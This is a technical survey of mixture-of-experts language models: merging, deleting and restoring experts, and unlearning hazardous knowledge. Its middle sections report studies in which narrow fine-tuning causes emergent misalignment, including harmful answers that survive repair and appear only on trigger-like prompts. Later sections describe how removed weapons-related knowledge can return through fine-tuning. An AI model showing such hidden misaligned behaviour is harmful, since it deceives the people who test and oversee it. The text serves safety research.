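*LEGO* describes a way to add experts to an existing MoE language model while limiting this interference. During training, the method pushes tokens from the new domain towards the new experts and keeps the old experts' weights close to their previous values. In the paper's experiments, this consistently improved the trade-off between learning the new domain and keeping earlier skills. But if the old experts' weights can still change slightly, deleting the new experts will not restore the earlier model exactly.

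*Nexus* (2025) describes a router that, like FlexOlmo's, starts from numerical summaries of each expert's training data. This helps it adapt when a developer adds an expert. The relative improvement over the baseline was at most 2.1 per cent for the initial MoE model, but 18.8 per cent after adding an expert for a new domain with limited fine-tuning data.

TNG, the company behind the Chimera models, has also written about extending MoE models with new domain expertise. Klagges, Dahlke and three co-authors published *Bring Your Own Expert!* on 10 November 2026, according to Plushcap's *Hugging Face Blog*.

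### Building the routers without training

Fanì and Ersoy combine dense models without further training. Their method, Dynamic Upcycling MoE (DUME), keeps the feed-forward networks as experts and averages everything else, as BTX does. It then calculates the router weights directly from text labelled by domain.

For each token, let x be the vector that reaches the router, and let y be a list with a 1 for the text's domain and a 0 for every other domain. DUME looks for router weights W that predict y from x, using ridge regression, a standard method that also penalises large weights. The solution is

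W = (A + λI)⁻¹b, with A = Σ xxᵀ and b = Σ xyᵀ,

where the sums run over all the tokens, λ sets the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. DUME then rescales each expert's router vector to the same length. To add a domain, the developer adds its tokens to the two sums and solves the equation again. To remove a domain, the developer subtracts them.

The table shows the combined models' scores relative to those of the separate domain models, which are set to 100 in their own domains. In this comparison, only BTX's routers were trained after merging, without the long joint training that Sukhbaatar and colleagues used.

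| Combined from | Method | Maths | Multilingual | Code | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter models | BTX | 43.7 | 99.8 | 105.1 | 59.0 | 76.9 |
| 3-billion-parameter models | DUME | 92.0 | 100.4 | 108.1 | 86.9 | 96.8 |
| 9-billion-parameter models | BTX | 121.4 | 93.8 | 91.5 | 43.7 | 87.6 |
| 9-billion-parameter models | DUME | 130.4 | 96.5 | 107.7 | 81.6 | 104.0 |

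The larger models' average of 104 per cent is above 100 only because of maths, where the separate model was a weak reference. That model often failed to put its answers in the right format, and the other experts seem to have corrected this. DUME averaged 95 per cent across the other three skills. Training the routers afterwards raised the four-skill average to 109.8 per cent.

### What remains after deleting an expert

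BAR's averaged parameters make removal harder than in FlexOlmo. Suppose the four domain runs give one entry in the embeddings these values:

| Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety | Average in BAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.014 |

If a developer deletes the safety expert, this entry stays at 0.014. It would have been 0.012 without the safety run, so part of the safety training remains in the model. Deleting all four domain experts would not restore the initial chat model either, because the anchor would still run with changed embeddings, attention and output head.

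Fanì and Ersoy give a formula for taking one model out of an average of D models:

θ_new = (D θ_average − θ_removed) / (D − 1).

In the example, this gives (4 × 0.014 − 0.020)/3 = 0.012, which is correct apart from any rounding errors. The developer needs the safety run's own value of 0.020, which the finished model does not contain, so someone who downloads only the finished BAR model can delete the safety expert but cannot calculate its share of the average.

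The correction can change the attention weights even if the deleted expert's training did not. The safety run had no reinforcement learning phase, so it contributes unchanged attention weights to the average. Removing it gives more weight to the changes from the maths and code runs.

The developer also has to retrain the routers without safety examples. BAR trains them on examples from all the domains together, so there is no separate safety contribution to subtract. Retraining takes fairly little compute because it requires only a small sample of data.

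DUME's routers are easier to correct, but subtracting the removed domain's sums may not be enough. DUME calculates the remaining domains' sums from vectors that have passed through the averaged attention layers. If the removed model contributed to that average, it still affects those sums, so the developer has to correct the average first and then recalculate the sums from the remaining domains' text. If every domain model kept the same frozen attention and embeddings, the stored sums remain valid and subtraction is enough.

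Fanì and Ersoy tested removal by taking experts out of DUME models one at a time. When only one domain model remained, the DUME models predicted text as well as it did on its own. They also tried leaving the original average in place, which is simpler, but recommend this only when the developer doesn't need to remove every trace of an expert.

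## Putting base-model experts back

Deleting an expert can undo a change only if the change added that expert. If fine-tuning altered experts that the base model already had, deleting them would also remove what they contributed before. Expert restoration avoids this by putting the base versions back. How much of the fine-tune this reverses depends on what else the training changed, and whether those changes can produce the same behaviour without the fine-tuned experts.

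### When restoration is exact

Number the routed experts in all the layers from 1 to n. Let Eᵢ be the weights of expert i in the base model, and let S be all the model's other weights. Fine-tuning turns these into

E′ᵢ = Eᵢ + Δᵢ and S′ = S + Δ_S,

where Δᵢ is the expert delta. If a developer then restores a set R of experts, the model has

- Eᵢ for every expert in R,
- Eᵢ + Δᵢ for every other expert,
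- S + Δ_S for everything else.

If R contains every expert with a nonzero delta and Δ_S is zero, restoration recovers the base model's weights exactly, regardless of how long training lasted or how large the deltas were.

Exact restoration also reverses any routing drift. The first layer receives the same vectors as in the base model, its router selects the same experts, and those experts compute the same outputs. The second layer then also receives the same vectors as in the base model, and so on through the remaining layers. ESFT makes this possible because it trains only routed experts.

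### What restoration can leave behind

If the developer restores only some of the changed experts, the other weight changes remain. The restored experts may also behave differently than they did in the base model, because changed experts in earlier layers alter the vectors that reach them. Nobody trained this combination of experts, so it may perform worse than both the base model and the fine-tuned one. Behaviours can also revert at different points. In TNG's threshold experiments, returning tensors to their V3-0324 values shortened the answers from the start but lowered the benchmark score only after more tensors had been returned.

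Changes to the shared parameters survive even if the developer restores every expert. These changes may make up much of the fine-tune, since DeepSeek's team achieved 79 per cent of the full gain by training only the shared experts of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Changes to attention also affect which experts run. *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) compares LoRA updates to different parts of OLMoE and Mixtral. Training attention moved expert use furthest from the original pattern, and training only the feed-forward networks moved it least.

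According to *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, ordinary fine-tuning adapts a model partly by sending tokens to different experts. ExpertCondenser, the method introduced in that paper, hardly changes the routing but changes the experts' outputs more. Restoring the base model's experts would probably reverse more of an ExpertCondenser fine-tune than of an ordinary one, though the developer would also have to remove the biases that ExpertCondenser adds.

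Lee and colleagues note that some widely used training tools have dropped load balancing or router training in post-training. A frozen router removes one obstacle to exact restoration, but attention has to stay frozen too. If attention is trained, the developer should save a copy of everything outside the routed experts. In DeepSeek-V3, this copy would hold only about 3 per cent of the parameters.

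Later training can also depend on changes to the experts that a developer wants to restore. Suppose a layer's output should reach 10 on some input, but the base model produces only 4. A first round of training changes expert A to add 3, and a second round changes expert B to add the remaining 3. Restoring A then lowers the output to 7. If the second round had started from the base model, B would have learned to add all 6. To get the model that the second round alone would have produced, the developer has to restore A and repeat that round.

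If both rounds trained the same expert, its weights are E + Δ₁ + Δ₂. Copying the base expert back removes both changes. Subtracting Δ₁ keeps the second change, but the result may not work well because Δ₂ was learned with Δ₁ already in place.

Subtraction can also leave an error if the model's weights are quantised, which means rounded to a small set of values to save space. Suppose a base weight is 0.032 and fine-tuning adds 0.006, giving 0.038. A format that stores only multiples of 0.010 rounds this to 0.040. Subtracting the delta then gives 0.034, which is 0.002 too high. The error in this format can be as large as 0.005. Copying the saved base weight restores 0.032 exactly.

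Subtraction can work if the base model used the same rounded values. Adding 0.006 to a base weight of 0.030 gives 0.036, which rounds to 0.040. Subtracting 0.006 then gives 0.034, which rounds back to 0.030. However, 4-bit formats usually set the step size separately for each group of weights. If fine-tuning changed the step size, the second rounding may produce a different value, a risk that copying the base weights avoids.

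### Why testing one expert at a time misleads

Suppose fine-tuning changed only experts A and B, and a test of the new skill gives these invented scores:

| Expert A | Expert B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 20 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | 50 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 45 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 60 |

Restoring expert A alone lowers the score from 60 to 45, a loss of 15 points. Restoring expert B alone lowers it to 50, a loss of 10. Restoring both lowers it to 20, a loss of 40, which is more than the 25 points the separate losses add up to.

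The developer could instead start from the base model and insert one fine-tuned expert at a time. Expert A alone would add 30 points and expert B alone would add 25. The sum of these gains, 55 points, overstates their combined effect, because inserting both experts would add only 40.

Both errors come from the same overlap, which equals

60 − 50 − 45 + 20 = −15.

The result would be zero if the two experts contributed independently. Here it is negative because either expert can supply the same 15 points, which are lost only when both are restored. Restoring A therefore removes 15 points if B is still fine-tuned, but 30 points if the developer has already restored B.

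One way to divide the 40 points is to average each expert's loss over both orders of restoration. This gives 22.5 points to A and 17.5 to B. Game theorists call these averages Shapley values. They sum to 40, but they do not predict the effect of restoring either expert alone. Calculating them exactly also takes much more computation as the number of changed experts grows, because 20 experts can form more than a million combinations.

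Such overlap can arise because a model picks one token at a time. Suppose a wrong token leads the right one by two points, and the changes to experts A and B each raise the right token's score by three. Either change alone is enough to produce the right answer, so restoring one expert has no visible effect, but restoring both brings back the wrong answer.

If either of two experts, A or B, is enough to cause an unwanted behaviour, restoring them one at a time brings no improvement, and a developer may wrongly conclude that neither is responsible. Restoring each half of the changed experts separately also fails if A and B are in different halves.

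Experts can also depend on each other. If the score stays at 20 unless both experts are fine-tuned, restoring either one removes the full 40-point gain, and the two losses add up to 80. The developer then needs to restore only one of them to remove the behaviour. To tell overlap from dependence, a developer needs to test groups of experts both by restoring base experts in the fine-tuned model and by inserting fine-tuned experts into the base model.

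Tests on single experts are still useful for shortlisting combinations. Xu and colleagues added up the effects of single replacements to choose five of 32 combinations. The five they chose had 90 per cent of the total effect of the five most influential combinations in Qwen3.6, and 94 per cent in Gemma4. But each combination involved only two or three experts, and a fine-tune can change hundreds.

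In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) raised the router scores of experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B often uses for a topic. Promoting one such expert in each of the middle layers raised the probability of words on that topic 17 to 28 times as much as promoting random experts did. Promoting only the few experts that the topic's Chinese and English words share raised it 2 to 4 times as much. This suggests that the effect is spread over many layers. If fine-tuning spreads a behaviour in a similar way, restoring a few experts may leave much of it in place.

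A small remaining effect can also grow as the model writes. Athmaram and colleagues promoted experts associated with clock times where the model would normally write Python code. When they did this for every token, the share of digits in the output rose from about 9 to 79 per cent. It still rose to 60 per cent when they promoted the experts for only the first four tokens, because digits already in the text make further digits more likely. A partly restored model might likewise continue an unwanted behaviour once it has started.

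### Emergent misalignment in MoE models

Restoration matters most for safety when fine-tuning on a narrow task has caused harmful behaviour outside that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they had selected, and 6 per cent on 48 they had fixed in advance.

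An MoE model might contain such damage better than a dense one, because training on code would mainly change the experts that process code and leave the experts used in conversation closer to their original state. Doan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B on insecure code and unsafe medical advice. The sparser models, which use a smaller share of their parameters for each token, showed less emergent misalignment.

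They also fine-tuned specific experts on the misaligned data. This could show whether changing those experts is enough to cause misalignment, but it doesn't test whether restoring them would remove the misalignment. Their abstract mentions no experiment that put base experts back.

A replication on Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B also found very little misalignment. The researchers trained the model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, and ran the same training on secure code for comparison. They collected 1,200 answers from the base model and from each of 34 training checkpoints. No checkpoint gave more than seven misaligned answers (0.6 per cent).

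The result is less certain than it might seem from the number of answers. Each type of training was run only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. A language model judged the answers from nine of the 35 versions, while the researchers used a keyword search and manual checks for the other 26. Nemotron combines attention with Mamba layers, which process text differently, so its resistance may be unrelated to its experts.

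The three models that Doan and colleagues used come from three developers and differ in training data, size and safety training as well as sparsity. With only three models, there is a one-in-six chance that misalignment would fall steadily as sparsity rises even if the two were unrelated.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested more models and found a pattern that sparsity does not explain. They used LoRA to train 12 open-weight models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. A language model rated their answers for alignment on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code version scored in each of two training runs, for the MoE models and the largest dense model to show an effect. "n.s." means the difference was not statistically significant.

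| Model | Routed experts that run | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 of 256 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 8 of 256 | 1.34 (n.s.) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8 of 128 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 8 of 128 | 0.34 (n.s.) | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 8 of 128 | 0.29 (n.s.) | 0.24 (n.s.) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 of 128 | 0.11 (n.s.) | 0.35 (n.s.) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 of 32 | −1.46 (n.s.) | −0.48 (n.s.) |
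| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | 0.99 (n.s.) | 2.06 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly misaligned in both runs. Both are sparse MoE models, and DeepSeek-V3.1, which runs only one in 32 of its routed experts, showed the largest effect. Qwen3-235B and the two Qwen3-30B models run the same fraction of their experts, yet their results differ. The two DeepSeek models' results also differ, and these models have the same architecture but different training after pre-training.

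Schreiber and Goldstein accept an earlier finding that MoE models are less vulnerable at small sizes, but conclude that size matters more than architecture. Their evidence for a size effect is limited because no dense open-weight model in the study had more than 70 billion parameters, so the study cannot show how a dense model as large as DeepSeek-V3.1 would respond. They acknowledge that the correlation with size could depend on the largest models or on differences between model families.

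The training data also mattered. When Schreiber and Goldstein instead trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned. The test included questions about safety and harm, so this result partly reflects what the models had learned directly. It still means that an MoE architecture does not reliably prevent the effects of harmful training from spreading.

Sparse models may also learn less from the same number of examples. If 8 of 128 experts run for each token, an average expert processes about 6 per cent of the tokens, compared with 25 per cent in Mixtral. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment from insecure code usually appeared late in training, so a sparse model might need more training to show it. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a counterexample, because its misalignment became detectable soon after step 8 of 40. A fair test of sparsity would compare models from one developer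 that share training data and differ only in their experts.

### Restoring other parts of a misaligned model

No published experiment seems to have restored base experts in an emergently misaligned MoE model. The closest evidence comes from dense models, where researchers have restored or disabled smaller parts.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on three kinds of harmful advice. In each fine-tuned model, they selected five attention heads, which are units that work in parallel within attention, and replaced those heads' contributions with the corresponding ones from the base model.

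| Training data | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% |

Replacing the selected heads' contributions worked better than replacing those of random heads in the same layers, and the answers stayed coherent. But between a quarter and three fifths of the misaligned answers remained. Restoring the heads' weights might have a different effect, because the heads would still receive vectors from earlier layers that had changed. In an MoE model, restoring the routed experts would not undo any changes to such heads.

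*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a related experiment on a model that gave about 32 per cent misaligned answers. The researchers replaced the vectors for the first few tokens at a chosen layer with those from the base model. The later layers then appeared less able to produce misaligned answers, though the researchers call this evidence weak. If the same holds in MoE models, restoring experts in early layers could weaken the effect of changed experts in later ones.

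Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that a sparse set of individual weights contributes to emergent misalignment. When they disabled these weights before fine-tuning, models could still learn the narrow behaviour but gave fewer misaligned answers elsewhere. In most cases, disabling weights identified with one kind of training data also reduced misalignment from another. This suggests that broad misalignment can be partly separated from the narrow behaviour. However, the researchers selected individual weights, while restoring an expert replaces millions of them. If the relevant weights are scattered over many experts, restoring whole experts would also remove much of the useful learning from fine-tuning.

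A very small weight change can cause broad misalignment. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained a rank-1 LoRA update to a single feed-forward matrix in layer 24 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using equal parts bad medical advice and ordinary chat. On average, 28.5 per cent of the resulting models' answers were misaligned. Restoring the original matrix would reverse the change exactly, because nothing else changed. An equivalent update to one routed expert in an MoE model would affect only the tokens that use that expert, so it might cause less misalignment or cause it only on certain prompts.

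### Repair by further training

A developer without a copy of the base experts can try to train the unwanted behaviour away. Early results made this look easy. Epifano recounts that OpenAI researchers took a version of GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code and realigned it within 35 steps of training on secure code or correct health advice. The researchers suggested that training on an unrelated subject mainly suppressed the misalignment.

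In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how robust such repairs are. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to remove most of the misaligned answers, and the second round of risky training did not bring them back.

Part of this success came from the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the two sets similar in length, the apparently rapid realignment largely disappeared, and training on risky answers could misalign a repaired model again. They used one base model and mostly one kind of advice, so the length effect may differ for other models or kinds of advice. Still, a repair that depends on the length of the training answers is poor evidence that the model has lost the harmful behaviour.

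Epifano found that the content of the repair data also matters. He continued training misaligned models on either corrected medical answers or generic chat, with the same number of examples, steps and answer tokens in each case. The corrected answers lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 12.5 percentage points more than generic chat did (95 per cent confidence interval 5.8 to 19.2). Correct answers to medical questions that were not in the harmful data worked about as well. Because the token counts were matched, the length problem that Rao and colleagues identified is unlikely to explain this result.

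A repair can also pass ordinary tests and still be incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Adding instructions before the question to format the answer as a Python string raised the rate about tenfold, but only to 0.41 per cent. Most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

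Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, an MoE model. After training on about 43,000 chat examples, it still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the insecure-code data. This may be because chat examples rarely use some of the experts that the code training changed, which would leave the harmful changes largely intact. Dubiński and colleagues did not examine routing, and they found similar results in models whose architectures are not public, so this explanation is untested. Repair training could also work by sending tokens to safer experts without fixing the harmful ones, as *RASA* reports for safety fine-tuning.

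Partial restoration can leave hidden traces of the fine-tune, so it needs the same tests as repair by training. Exact restoration leaves no such traces, but it also removes everything useful that the model gained from fine-tuning.

A developer who has the base experts can restore them exactly and then repeat the fine-tune with better data. Epifano's results suggest that correcting bad examples works better than deleting them. Deleting a quarter of the harmful examples lowered the misalignment rate only from 28.5 to 26.8 per cent, while replacing the same examples with correct answers lowered it to 19.5 per cent. With half of the harmful examples, the rates were 26.3 per cent for deletion and 14.1 per cent for correction.

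A developer can also restore the experts from an earlier stage of the same fine-tune. This brings back the earlier model exactly if the training changed only experts and the developer saved all of them at that stage. Schreiber and Goldstein found that DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-code task by step 8 in one run and all of it in the other, before misalignment was detectable. Across the seven training runs that led to misalignment, the model had an average of 93 per cent of the task skill at the last safe stage.

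This worked much less well for reckless medical advice. Misalignment appeared after 39 per cent of the progress on average, and no model had a safe stage with at least 90 per cent of the task skill. So whether a developer can remove the harm and keep the skill depends partly on how closely the two are related.

### An experiment that would test restoration directly

A direct test could fine-tune Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is small enough for many research groups to use. The training data could be bad medical advice, which caused misalignment more reliably than insecure code. The researchers would train only the routed experts. They would first have to check that this causes misalignment at all, since Schreiber and Goldstein also trained attention. They would also need several training runs and comparison models trained on correct medical advice.

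The experiment could then proceed as follows:

1. Restore all the changed experts and confirm that the weights match the base model.
2. Rank the changed experts by the size of their deltas, by how often medical questions use them and by how often general questions use them.
3. Restore increasingly large groups from each ranking, and measure both the narrow skill and the rate of misaligned answers.
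4. Restore random groups with the same number of experts in each layer and deltas of similar size.
5. Insert the same groups of fine-tuned experts into the base model, to find out which ones are enough to cause misalignment.

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) describes useful controls for such a test. The researchers disturb a model's processing of a question, then restore one expert's undisturbed contribution to see whether the model recovers the right fact. They choose experts on one set of questions and evaluate them on another. They also compare each chosen expert with others that the router selected for the same question in the same layer. Without this comparison, an expert might seem especially important when any active expert would have helped as much.

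The test questions should include some that resemble the training data, since a repaired model can appear safe on ordinary questions. The results could have several explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Misaligned answers fall to the base rate and the narrow skill remains | The two behaviours depend on different expert deltas |
| Both fall together | They depend on the same deltas |
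| Neither falls until most of the experts are back | Several groups of experts can produce each behaviour |
| Random groups work as well as chosen ones | The amount of restored change matters more than its location |

A second version of the experiment would train attention along with the experts and then restore only the experts. Comparing the two versions would show how much misalignment the changed attention can sustain by itself. The second version is closer to what developers would face, because standard LoRA fine-tuning often changes both attention and experts.

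## Removing knowledge with its experts, and who can undo the removal

Restoring base experts removes only what fine-tuning added. If the base model learned something hazardous during pre-training, the developer has no earlier version to restore. Researchers have tried to remove such knowledge by retraining the expert that processes it most, by moving it into new experts and then deleting those experts, and by training models whose experts specialize by subject from the start.

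### Unlearning through a single expert

Unlearning is further training that is meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge and keep the rest. It usually minimises

L = L_forget + λ L_retain,

where L_forget falls as the model gets worse at the text to forget, L_retain measures errors on other text, and λ sets the balance. The simplest method, gradient ascent, raises the model's ordinary loss on the text to forget. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that this text pushes the vectors at a chosen layer towards a fixed random direction, while the vectors for other text stay where they were.

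Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *SEUF* that removing knowledge with methods such as gradient ascent damages MoE models much more than dense ones. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons and cyberattacks, where guessing scores 25 per cent. Gradient ascent lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's WMDP score from 41.9 to 29.5 per cent, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, the general exam benchmark, from 59.8 to 33.9.

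They trace the damage to routing drift. As unlearning went on, the model sent the text it was meant to forget to fewer and fewer of the original experts. Freezing the routers did not stop the drift. The forget loss fell partly because tokens moved to experts that had little to do with the subject, and those experts then learned to fail on it. The experts that held the knowledge stopped running on this text, so the training no longer changed them.

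SEUF keeps the unlearning in one place:

1. Run more than 100,000 tokens of the text to forget through the model and score every expert by its average gate value, as in ESFT-Gate.
2. Select the expert with the highest score in the whole model.
3. Freeze everything except that expert and its router.
4. Apply any unlearning method, with an added penalty that keeps the expert selected.

The penalty is

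L_anchor = ‖g − a‖²,

where g is the list of gate values in that layer, and a has a 1 for the chosen expert and a 0 for every other. If three experts have gate values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is the chosen one, the penalty is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. It falls to zero as the first expert's gate value approaches one.

The table shows percentage scores with RMU. A good result has a WMDP score near 25 and an MMLU score near the original.

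| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.9 | 59.8 | 38.0 | 55.5 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 35.6 | 25.3 | 45.4 |
| RMU with SEUF | 25.4 | 53.5 | 28.6 | 54.2 |
| RMU on a random expert | 35.1 | 59.5 | 27.2 | 51.8 |

SEUF changes only 0.06 per cent of the parameters in these models. Changing more experts lowered the MMLU score. With gradient ascent on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and about the same amount of forgetting in each case, the score was 51.0 after changing one expert, 46.5 after changing six in the same layer, and 25.7 after changing six in different layers.

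Zhuang and colleagues conclude that choosing the right expert is crucial, but the results for random experts only partly support this. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, targeting a random expert lowered the WMDP score slightly more than targeting the chosen one.

One expert in one layer is also unlikely to have held all the knowledge that these questions test, since ablating a single expert usually does little damage. RMU may instead train the expert to disrupt the vectors that later layers receive. Those layers may still hold knowledge that the model can no longer use. In that case, anyone with the original expert and router can bring the knowledge back by restoring them.

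Zhuang and colleagues tested SEUF against adversarial prompts optimised to make the model answer. On a benchmark of real-world facts, the unlearned model scored 1 per cent with or without these prompts. This is encouraging for a model that users can reach only through a company's interface, but people who download the weights can also train the model further.

### Moving knowledge into experts that a developer can delete

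*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma et al., 2026) presents REX, a method intended to separate hazardous knowledge from the rest of a model before removing it. REX starts with a finished MoE model and two sets of text, target text on the hazardous subject and general text.

1. For each expert, subtract how often the router selects it on general text from how often it does so on target text.
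2. In every layer, copy the eight experts with the largest differences, along with their router vectors.
3. Scale down the eight originals, to between 0.3 and 0.7 of their strength.
4. Train on both sets of text. Target text can change only the copies and the routers. General text can change only the original experts and the routers, and cannot use the copies.
5. Delete the copies and their router vectors.
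6. Apply a light round of RMU to the remaining experts in a few early layers.

The subtraction in the first step keeps the method from copying experts that the router selects often for all kinds of text. For example, if the router selects expert A for 12 per cent of target tokens and 11 per cent of general tokens, and expert B for 7 per cent and 1 per cent, REX copies B. The router selects A more often for the target text, but B has the larger difference, at 6 percentage points compared with 1.

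During the fourth step, two extra penalties steer the routing. One gives the copies a large share of the gate value on target text and a small share on general text. The other keeps the copies' scores on general tokens below the cut-off for selection. On biology text, the copies' share of the gate value rose from 17–27 per cent to 65–76 per cent.

In four of the six experiments, the copies' learning rate was zero, so their weights did not change after copying. Training adjusted the routers to use the copies and the original experts to work without them.

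The results below are percentage scores on the biology part of WMDP for three open-weight models.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Intern-S2 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Copies deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| RMU only, nothing deleted | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |

Deletion alone left most of the knowledge in place. It removed about a third of Qwen3.5's and Intern-S2's advantage over the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and a sixth of Gemma 4's. The choice of experts mattered, since deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2 barely changed its score.

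Removing hazardous biology with the full procedure also removes a good deal of ordinary biology. Qwen3.5's MMLU score fell from 82.4 to 77.2, and more than half of that loss came from ten biology and health subjects, where the score fell from 86.9 to 66.9. On the other subjects it fell from 81.7 to 79.0.

When Jin and colleagues put the copies back into the final Qwen3.5 model, its score rose from 32.4 to 80.8. They take this as evidence that the copies store the target knowledge. But before the RMU step, the model scored 62.9 without the copies, so the remaining parameters also held much of that knowledge. Such overlap makes tests on single experts misleading. Part of the rise may also have come from rerouting, since tokens that go to the copies partly avoid the experts that RMU changed.

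### Relearning after the experts are gone

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed. The order of the steps made a large difference.

| What the developer or user did | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Intern-S2 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU only, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Deletion and RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
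| Deletion and RMU, copies put back, fine-tuning, copies deleted again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the result in the last row. With the copies attached, the router sends them tokens related to the target subject. Much of what the model relearns is therefore stored in the copies and disappears when the developer deletes them. This helps a developer who wants to fine-tune a model before releasing it.

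People who download the released model do not have the copies. The second row shows a case closer to theirs, in which Qwen3.5's score rose from 32.4 to 63.0 although nobody had trained it on biology. The new scores for Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 are almost identical to those after deletion alone, so ordinary fine-tuning seems to have undone the RMU step and left the effect of the deletion intact. More of the removal survived in Gemma 4 than this explanation predicts. The same was true of all three models in cybersecurity, where Qwen3.5's score rose only from 28.2 to 35.9.

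These experiments give a lower bound on how much of the knowledge can return, because they do not include training on hazardous text, which someone trying to recover that knowledge would use.

### Training experts to divide up by subject

Knowledge is difficult to remove from a finished model because pre-training has spread it throughout. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) change pre-training in *EMO*. The tokens of one document usually concern the same subject, so *EMO* routes all of them to experts from a shared pool.

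For a document with T tokens, let pₜ be the router's probabilities for token t. The pool in each layer consists of the d experts with the highest values of

(1/T) Σₜ pₜ.

The router sets the probabilities of experts outside the document's pool to zero, rescales the rest to add up to one, and selects the top experts for each token as usual. With a pool of 32, for example, a document about medicine and one about football can each use only 32 experts, but the two sets can differ. The method needs no subject labels.

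Two details made this work. Load balancing normally encourages tokens to spread over all the experts, which conflicts with the shared pool when the load is balanced over only a few documents at a time. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore balanced it over many documents at once. They also drew a new pool size at random for each document, because a model trained with one size performed poorly with any other.

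They trained a model with 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active per token, on a trillion tokens. It has 128 experts per layer, one of them shared. For comparison, they trained a standard MoE model with the same design on the same data. They then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject and tested the model on that subject.

| Experts kept | Loss in EMO | Loss in the standard model |
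|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | About 1 point | About 10 points |
| 12.5 per cent | About 3 points | About 15 points |

The complete EMO model scored 42.8 on MMLU, against 42.4 for the standard model. It did slightly worse on tests that require written answers, including school maths problems, where it scored 12.0 against 13.9. When Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens by their routing, EMO's groups matched subjects such as health or US politics, while the standard model's groups matched kinds of word, such as prepositions.

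These results show that a small set of experts is enough to handle a subject. Removing those experts removes the knowledge only if the model then fails at the subject. The shared expert, attention and the other routed experts may all hold some of the same knowledge. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off the experts for risky biomedical knowledge as a possible future use.

In a first attempt at exchanging experts, they also fine-tuned a set of 32 separately and put it back in place of the original 32. The full model improved, though it did not match the fine-tuned set running alone. The upgrade to BAR's code expert also carried over only in part.

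Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested removal after pre-training in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, closely resembles an MoE model but has no learned router. Each layer has a main feed-forward network that always runs and a small extra module for each sensitive subject that the developer can turn on or off. Text on virology always trains the virology module but only sometimes changes the rest of the model. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as never training on that subject, and the models resisted relearning about as well as models that had never been trained on it. The relearning test was mild, using only about half a million tokens.

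### Comparison with filtering the training data

A developer can also leave hazardous text out of pre-training, since fine-tuning cannot recover knowledge that a model never learned. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training.

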